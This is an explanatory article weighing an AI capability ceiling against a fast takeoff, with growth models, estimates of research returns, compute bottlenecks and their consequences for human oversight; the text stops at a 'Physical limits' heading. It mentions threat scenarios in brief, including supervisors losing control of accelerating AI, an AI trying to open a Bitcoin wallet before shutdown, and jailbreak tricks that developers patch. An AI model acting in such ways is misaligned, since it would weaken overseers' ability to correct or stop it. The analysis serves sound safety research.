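# AI capability ceiling or fast takeoff: which is more likely, and what each means for human oversight

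## What a capability ceiling, a fast takeoff and human oversight are

A capability ceiling is an upper limit on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. The limit may apply to every method of building them or only to one. In a fast takeoff, AI progress speeds up so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop AI systems and the work that produces them. Researchers disagree about whether a ceiling or a takeoff is more likely. The answer matters for oversight because supervision takes time and supervisors need some understanding of what they supervise.

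The dispute is decades old, but there is now some data on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper on automating AI research and development, reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Some of its 22 authors are from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports, with some scepticism, an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled.

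### Good's argument and Bostrom's speeds

The classic argument for a takeoff comes from the mathematician Irving John Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He welcomed this prospect, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

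Good's reasoning describes a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. The reasoning does not establish how fast AI would improve, since each round might add less than the one before or take longer. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) deliberately applies the term even to loops whose gains quickly dwindle.

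In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a machine of human-level intelligence to a superintelligence, a system far beyond people in virtually every area. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), this takeoff is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A slow takeoff gives people enough time to adapt. In a moderate one they can respond, but without much confidence that the response will be good enough. In a fast one they can do almost nothing new, and the outcome depends on the preparations they made beforehand. Productivity Readers (2020), a blog digest of the chapter, quotes Bostrom's remark that the game might be lost before anybody noticed anything unusual.

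Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He reasoned that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself supplies most of that effort. After that point, each gain in ability adds to the effort, so growth accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

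Grace, who wrote the summary for a reading group on the book, was not persuaded, partly because she doubted that more effort reliably speeds up progress. Public funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, yet some of the measures of progress she looked at in those technologies continued in almost straight lines. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes a different objection from the economist Robin Hanson. He argues that "intelligence" is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it, and no single project could plausibly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. His argument is a reason to doubt a takeoff inside one project, but the whole field might still speed up together.

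Later writers kept Bostrom's terms but changed the thresholds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare this definition with Bostrom's in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. They point out that even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards. The two definitions can also classify the same takeoff differently, because capabilities could leap inside a laboratory before anyone outside uses the new systems.

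### Speed and height

How fast AI improves and how far it can improve are separate questions. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every period, so it doubles at regular intervals, and it has no upper limit. An S-curve looks like an exponential at first, then flattens as it nears a limit, as a population does when it runs short of food. A third kind of curve is steeper than both because it doubles at ever shorter intervals and grows without limit in a finite time.

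The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a toy example of this last curve in 1985, which Ord retells. In it, computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on those computers do the research for the next doubling. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, at which point the curve reaches infinity.

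Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Such a curve may still describe much of the path and then fail near some limit, just as an exponential fits the lower part of an S-curve. A fast takeoff can therefore end at a ceiling. If the ceiling were ten doublings above today's level, or about a thousand times higher, AI would reach it in ten years at one doubling a year. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, AI would reach it in just under two years, and people would have about eight fewer years to react.

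A takeoff's speed is also separate from whether it is discontinuous or concentrated, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes the three. The report calls a takeoff discontinuous if it far exceeds what past trends would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else. A fast takeoff could still continue an earlier trend and leave several developers at about the same level.

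A capability ceiling could lie below, near or far above human ability. Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who think present methods will stall short of general human intelligence because the resulting systems lack abilities such as causal reasoning. Some of these researchers think the systems also lack the inventiveness to discover methods that would overcome this. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, once suggested a limit near the human level. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he supposed that exponentially growing complexity might hold back both machines and brains, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to more knowledge. Bengio has since put his name to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which takes an intelligence explosion seriously. Bostrom thought AI could go far beyond human ability, and that the distance from a village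 idiot to Einstein was probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence.

Describing AI by a single "human level" is a simplification, because its ability relative to people varies by task. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, while OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. So a ceiling below human ability could now hold only for some kinds of work.

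### Plateau, steady progress and fast takeoff

AI could take any of three courses from here. One is a *plateau*, a long period in which AI capability barely rises. A capability ceiling would cause a plateau. A shortage of chips, data or money, or an agreement to stop development, might also cause one, but that plateau could end when the shortage or agreement ended.

*Steady progress* means that measures of capability keep growing at roughly their recent exponential rate. "Steady" describes that rate and doesn't imply calm. In 2023, AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. By 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete tasks that take hours to days. Steady progress could also continue after AI systems take over the research. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which hardware, data or missing theoretical insights would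 still limit the pace, so a decade or more might separate fully automated research from superintelligence.

A convenient measure of a *fast takeoff* is a year of progress at today's pace arriving in about five weeks, or roughly ten times today's speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach this speed within about a year and a half if AI systems did all AI research, extra research effort kept yielding as much progress as past data suggest it has, and nothing else got in the way. Because the figure depends on all of these assumptions, it is useful as a unit of speed but not as evidence of how likely that speed is. It is also much slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which takes minutes to days, and closer to what he called moderate.

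A fast takeoff and a capability ceiling can follow one another. For example, a takeoff might last two years and then plateau. A takeoff might also build gradually, since AI systems that speed up research slightly will probably come before systems that speed it up modestly, and those before systems that transform it. Christiano and others expect this sequence to give people warning.

### How developers train and run AI models

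The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce each error. Further training develops particular skills. In mathematics and programming, the model often attempts problems with checkable answers, software marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics but doubts that it carries over to the rest of research, where somebody has to choose the hypotheses and notice that an approach has failed. Training one of the most advanced models can take three months or more.

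After training the model, the developer can run many copies of it at once. A copy given tools and a goal can work through a long task as an agent, writing and testing code as it goes.

AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to train and run models, and they need more, called research compute, for experiments that test new ideas. The data include text from the internet, demonstrations by human experts and, increasingly, material generated by models. Algorithms are the methods for training and running models, and better ones raise *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning that a given capability takes less compute.

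When AI systems do the research, making them more efficient also enlarges the research workforce. If a model needs half as much computation to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes models that work at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's.

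Better hardware would also add to the workforce, but it usually takes years because of factories and construction, whereas a company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost at once. Much of the debate therefore concerns a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, a fast takeoff that comes from better algorithms, data and code without more computing hardware. Even that could be slowed, because researchers, human or artificial, must wait for experiments and training runs to finish and have a limited number of chips for experiments.

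### What oversight consists of

To oversee an AI system, people have to understand roughly what it can do and how it does it, check its output, test it before release and monitor it in use. When they find a fault, they have to correct it, usually by retraining or restricting the system, and if that fails they have to be able to switch it off. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes an easy case in which a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Even then, somebody has to be watching, recognise the attempt as a problem and have a working off switch. Overseeing AI development also means deciding which systems to train next and how much of the research to hand over to AI systems.

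A fast takeoff would make human oversight harder. When users now find a trick that gets a language model to ignore its rules, the developer can patch the fault in the next version. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that in a fast takeoff developers might have to find every such fault in advance, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely before the fix was ready. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give further reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers would know what sort of system they were dealing with, and growing public concern might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much work on achieving a good outcome. Competitors would also have time to catch up, which would help preserve the existing balance of power.

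People do not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happens in a world where everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is about a tenth of an ordinary waking day, the same tenfold handicap as in the five-week yardstick. Automation can weaken oversight in another way. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research themselves, they may lose both the chances to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

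How capable AI becomes matters separately from how fast it improves, because it affects the *capability gap*, which is how far an AI system exceeds the people or tools that supervise it. If AI rose quickly to a ceiling near human ability, supervisors would have little time to prepare, but they could still follow much of what the system did. They would have decades to prepare for a slow rise far beyond human ability, but might still end up unable to judge the systems' work.

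The two broad proposals for keeping up are *human enhancement* and *governance*. Enhancement would raise people's own cognitive ability, bringing supervisors closer to the AI systems they oversee. Possible methods include biological means such as drugs or genetic selection, connecting brains to computers, and close use of AI tools. Bostrom considered several of these routes and thought AI the more plausible path to superintelligence, partly because genetic enhancement takes effect only once children grow up. Governance would use laws, agreements, company rules and institutions to direct or limit AI development. Ord mentions measures such as monthly speed limits on gains in capability and compulsory pauses when AI systems reach set levels. These limits would slow AI development until supervisors were ready.

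## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

How long supervisors would have to prepare depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, which Good's argument left open. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research effort turns into new technology. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it, replacing some or all of the human researchers with AI systems.

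### The growth equation

The version that Chan and colleagues use is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour, human or machine. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps at any one time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. When β is positive, each further 1% of improvement takes more work than the last.

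Economists have reason to expect a positive β. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined fields such as computer hardware and agriculture. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, these fields needed substantially more research labour over time to keep progressing at the same rate.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

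growth rate = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies hire. If the workforce stays the same size, progress slows because A keeps rising and makes the bottom of the fraction larger. To hold the growth rate constant, the workforce must grow fast enough for E^λ to keep pace with A^β. Software quality then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of the workforce, and this ratio is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, doubling the workforce eventually doubles software quality twice, a fourfold gain.

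Automation matters because software quality then determines the size of the workforce. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software means proportionally more researchers, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially. Because λ is larger than β exactly when r is above 1, the debate centres on r.

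If λ is 1 and β is 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take a year and the third two years. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling again took six months, infinitely many doublings would take less than two years in total.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for a different quantity, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt after full automation, which is 1+λ−β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ widely. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. From here on, r means λ/β.

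The feedback loop depends on the assumption that E is proportional to A. This holds exactly if A measures how little compute a model needs to run, but existing estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model. Better training methods on the same chips produce a more capable model rather than more copies of it, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill, who examined the evidence for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. By the same reasoning, one brilliant AI researcher might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could, and a gain in capability would then add more to the research than the equation allows. Ord concludes that these models describe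 an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r, the number of doublings of output per doubling of input, from historical data if they can measure both. Ho and Whitfill tried this for computer vision (software that interprets images), reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and reward), and language models. They measured output by how quickly each field had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They measured input by counting published papers, a rough stand-in for the number of researchers and their productivity.

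The central estimates of r fell between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues give a 90% probability that the true value for language models lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The corresponding ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. At face value, acceleration after full automation looks more likely than not in all three fields, but in the other two the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

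Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which link the layers of a neural network and owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers would omit. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs. By their figures, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became roughly three times as efficient each year. If compute counts for two thirds of the research input and staff for one third, roughly their shares of research spending, r is about 0.96. Changing the measure of input moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it. The second estimate, however, omits the academic research that OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than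 OpenAI's, so including them would raise r again.

Both estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, which may have made r look too high. Researchers usually infer software progress by estimating how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and crediting the rest to better software. But some software helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. One example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

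*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two formulas. In the usual one, capability equals software quality multiplied by training compute. With both at 10, capability is 100, and raising software quality to 1,000 raises capability to 10,000. In the other formula, software helps only up to the level of compute available, so the same improvement leaves capability at 100 until the developer buys more chips. This second formula is deliberately extreme, but a software-driven intelligence explosion would by definition have little new hardware, and the returns seen when new hardware was plentiful may not carry over. One reply is that researchers looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and that they might find other methods if it stopped.

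Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates count only improvements to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out gains from later training and from software that lets a model use tools, although both have made models much more useful. Chan and colleagues add that AI researchers might get around a compute shortage by designing experiments that need less compute or by learning more from small ones. Researchers currently have no good way to add up the errors in each direction, so the historical record supports an r near or somewhat above 1 but cannot show that it exceeds 1.

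### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues derived the five-week yardstick by using these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next one takes about 76% as long as the last.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The next doublings take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. For the growth rate to become ten times as high, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the doublings together:

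4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By month 17, software quality would have risen about 500-fold. If the calculation continues, quality becomes infinite at about 19 months, less than two months later. The equation must fail before then, but one cannot tell from the equation whether it fails before or after month 17.

The date is also less certain than the threshold. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio r = λ/β, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ−β, and the data pin down the ratio much better than they pin down each exponent. The estimate of 1.40 for λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model sets λ no higher than 1, since colleagues get in each other's way, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, reaching tenfold speed takes about 23 months. If λ is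 0.5, it takes about 44. For the same r, supervisors could therefore have anywhere from a year and a half to nearly four years.

The timetable also depends on the starting pace. A first doubling of 4.5 months means that software improves more than sixfold a year, whereas Ho and Whitfill assume a tripling in their calculation for OpenAI. Starting with a tripling would lengthen the 17 months to about 29, though if software has been improving faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed, r should be higher too. The timetable might also be too long, because it starts at today's speed and leaves out any immediate jump when a very large AI workforce takes over from a few thousand people.

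Another weakness is that the equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With a large enough workforce, the equation predicts almost unlimited progress in an afternoon. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many outstanding researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply those inputs many times over within a few years. Philip Trammell, an economist who worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate from data.

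### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

The equation so far omits research compute, which would stay roughly fixed in a software-driven intelligence explosion while the number of researchers multiplied. The effect of fixed compute depends on how well labour can substitute for it. More or better researchers might design experiments carefully, discard bad ideas before testing them and learn what they need from small trials. Alternatively, most worthwhile ideas might need large tests that reasoning cannot replace.

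Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for research effort to keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, like drivers and lorries, and adding one without the other soon stops helping. Their conditions for explosive growth after full automation, rewritten in terms of r and β, are as follows.

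| Relation between labour and research compute | σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | above 1 | r above 1 |
| Intermediate case | exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research input above 1 |
| Complements | below 1 | β below 0 |

The condition in the bottom row is very demanding. With a fixed number of chips, research effort reaches a maximum however many AI researchers there are. Progress may jump when AI researchers are added, but it then slows unless ideas become easier to find as software improves (a negative β). In that case, even a human research team of constant size would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

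The condition for acceleration is also hard to meet in the intermediate case. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, which divides every estimate of r by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and acceleration would require an original r above 3. On current estimates, a software-driven explosion is therefore plausible only if labour can replace compute fairly easily.

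Whitfill and Wu tested whether compute can replace labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not every company existed for the whole period, so there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should shift heavily towards compute as chips become cheaper relative to staff. In the simplest specification, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, well into the range where the two are substitutes.

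The other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Its input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is the company's research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory does not allow negative values. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

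The answers differ because, relative to wages, the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Because chips became much cheaper, buying more of them looks like replacing expensive labor with cheap compute. But the leading models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute despite the rising price of experiments, so they probably cannot do without it.

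The data cannot show which of the two accounts is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of large experiments never changed, although the second specification depends on that number. The ratio may also be far off, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the results, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both values of σ could be wrong.

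More efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck in the second account, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments might remove it. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but a fixed advantage like this raises the limit without removing it. The limit would keep rising only if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by experiment, for instance by randomly assigning teams different compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They concede that tests at the largest scale would be too expensive for almost anyone outside the leading companies.

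### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that AI improves continuously, as if each better system could contribute to research as soon as someone thought of it. In practice, someone has to design, train and test each system before it can help develop the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that it changes the models' predictions.

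Suppose every round takes three months, so there are forty rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so AI capability is still finite after any number of years, however much each round adds. Now suppose each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, so the rounds take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into six months, and capability could pass every finite level in that time even if each round added only the same small amount.

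Ord proves that the curve becomes vertical at a finite date only if all the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up to an infinite amount. If the rounds took 3 months, then half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the total time would grow without limit and the curve would never become vertical, even though each round was shorter than the last. Any minimum round length, even one day, also rules out a vertical curve, however large the gains.

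Growth can still be very fast when each round takes a fixed time. Suppose a system starts at 1 and in each three-month round adds the square of its current level. In the continuous version of this model, the system reaches infinity after three months. In the version with separate rounds, it reaches only 2 by then, but the next three rounds take it to 6, 42 and 1,806, all within a year of the start. Ord's result removes the infinity from the models but leaves most of the danger, since supervisors could lose control long before growth became infinite.

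Generation times probably have a minimum. Ord's examples range from decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, through months for better basic training, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and, on their own, would soon run out of gains. Ord also discusses *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training. Eth and Davidson did not suggest that this could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to stop falling at some finite length.

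If that is right, an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Progress would start out exponential, driven by humans, then speed up as AI took over the work and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, as long as each round still improved the system by the same percentage. Eventually it would level off. The growth equation describes only the phase when progress is speeding up.

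The ninth doubling in the 17-month timetable takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. For the timetable to hold, much of the improvement would have to come from methods that do not need a complete new training run, or training would have to become much shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go. Long training runs would at least give supervisors regular intervals in which to test one system before the next arrived, though the next might be far more capable.

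### Feedback through chips and the economy

Compute can also grow, because AI can help to design chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes other sectors more productive. Better software helps to design better chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and a richer economy pays for more software and chips. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone may be strong enough together. If the threshold is 1, for example, a software loop of strength 0.6 and an economic loop of strength 0.5 would each fade alone, but their combined strength would exceed the threshold.

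Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article on the same research, that AI would reach the threshold for explosive growth by automating only 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward that threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in chip research. In a simulation with all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere automated, output reaches infinity within six years.

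These figures depend on the basic model's generous assumption that a very large amount of AI labour can compensate for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. If those tasks were indispensable, each additional AI worker would contribute less than the last, and the acceleration would fade. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. However, Chan and colleagues observe that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

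Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode, so the 13% figure is of little use to supervisors as a warning sign. The route through chips and investment would be slower than one through software alone, which might give governments more time to respond. But growth in chips would weaken the argument that a fixed supply of compute must stop the loop.

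### How strong the feedback is today

The threshold of r = 1 applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that researchers can examine sooner, which is whether AI's present contribution is already enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

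Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. Under full automation, the standard model assumes that research effort rises in exact proportion to software quality, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. While people still do part of the work, the product of those two terms can be much less than 1.

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third term at about 6.5 from the relationship between the index and training compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one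 point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise the company's research productivity by at least 15%.

The observed figure seems to be lower. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Since then, Anthropic's best models have gained 16 points, and its engineers have reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Higher output per engineer also does not necessarily speed up research as a whole by the same amount, since research also needs compute.

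The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures applied at Anthropic, each point would be worth only 2% to 4%, and the loop would be 3.5 to 7 times too weak. But one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other numbers unchanged, this would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

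The 9% figure also rests on an average since early 2025. Recent models have raised research productivity more per point than early ones did, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than that figure suggests. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but this does not show that the company has crossed the threshold, because a company can also speed up by adding staff and chips. In a research note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

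The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas on Cunningham and colleagues' main figures it would have to be less than twice as strong. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but doubts that its progress will become self-sustaining without a major conceptual advance. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's models complete research tasks without human help far less reliably than benchmarks suggest. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation is close, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because an AI system that often needs help may still make its users much more productive.

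Naam's view is useful partly because he is outside the small group that developed most of these models. Whitfill is an author of three of the works discussed here and Davidson of three others, and several of the calculations reuse the same estimates of software progress. The papers' broad agreement on the method is therefore weaker support for it than their number might suggest.

Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. AI is likely to help with some parts of the research more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to zero would halve the total, and the gains would then stop unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some components also have little room for improvement.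 For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Computers can check whether an algorithm has become more efficient, so AI systems could improve rapidly at making algorithms more efficient, as at coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. If they are right, the usefulness of AI in the wider economy would be a poor guide to how fast it was advancing inside the companies that build it, and outside supervisors who judged progress by that usefulness would notice the acceleration late.

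## Arguments that AI capability has an upper limit

The growth equation contains no ceiling, so it cannot show where progress would stop. The arguments for a ceiling come from philosophy, physics and the practice of training models. Some concern an absolute limit on any machine, while others concern a limit on one method of building AI, which a better method could remove. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns against assuming that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence. An explosion might stop well below those limits, and two explosions might stop at different levels.

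### Whether intelligence has a maximum

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) starts from a definition he developed with Shane Legg, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure this with a score between 0 and 1, which averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face and gives simpler environments more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. If this score captures what intelligence is, then intelligence has a maximum. No real machine could reach it, because no computer can carry out AIXI's calculations.

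Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and extra intelligence doesn't help a player who already knows it. Chess also has a perfect strategy in theory, but it is infeasible to find it by searching every line to the end of the game, so players can only get closer to it.

Whether approaching an upper limit in this way counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale. Suppose a program's score I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. The gains shrink towards zero, but on the scale 1/(1−I) the same program goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or holds power.

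The best reply to this argument is that a maximum far above human ability would restrain AI very little. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum, though he cannot rule it out. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. So this ceiling would be absolute, but probably well above human ability. If people were close to it, supervisors would benefit, because the best AI systems would differ from people mainly in speed and in how much information they had. Supervisors could then record what the systems did and follow it in slow motion.

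Particular tasks can have much lower ceilings than intelligence as a whole. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), which derives a different formal maximum, gives driving as an example, since a more intelligent person would probably not drive any better. Intelligence also doesn't help anyone find meaning in random noise.

### Physical limits

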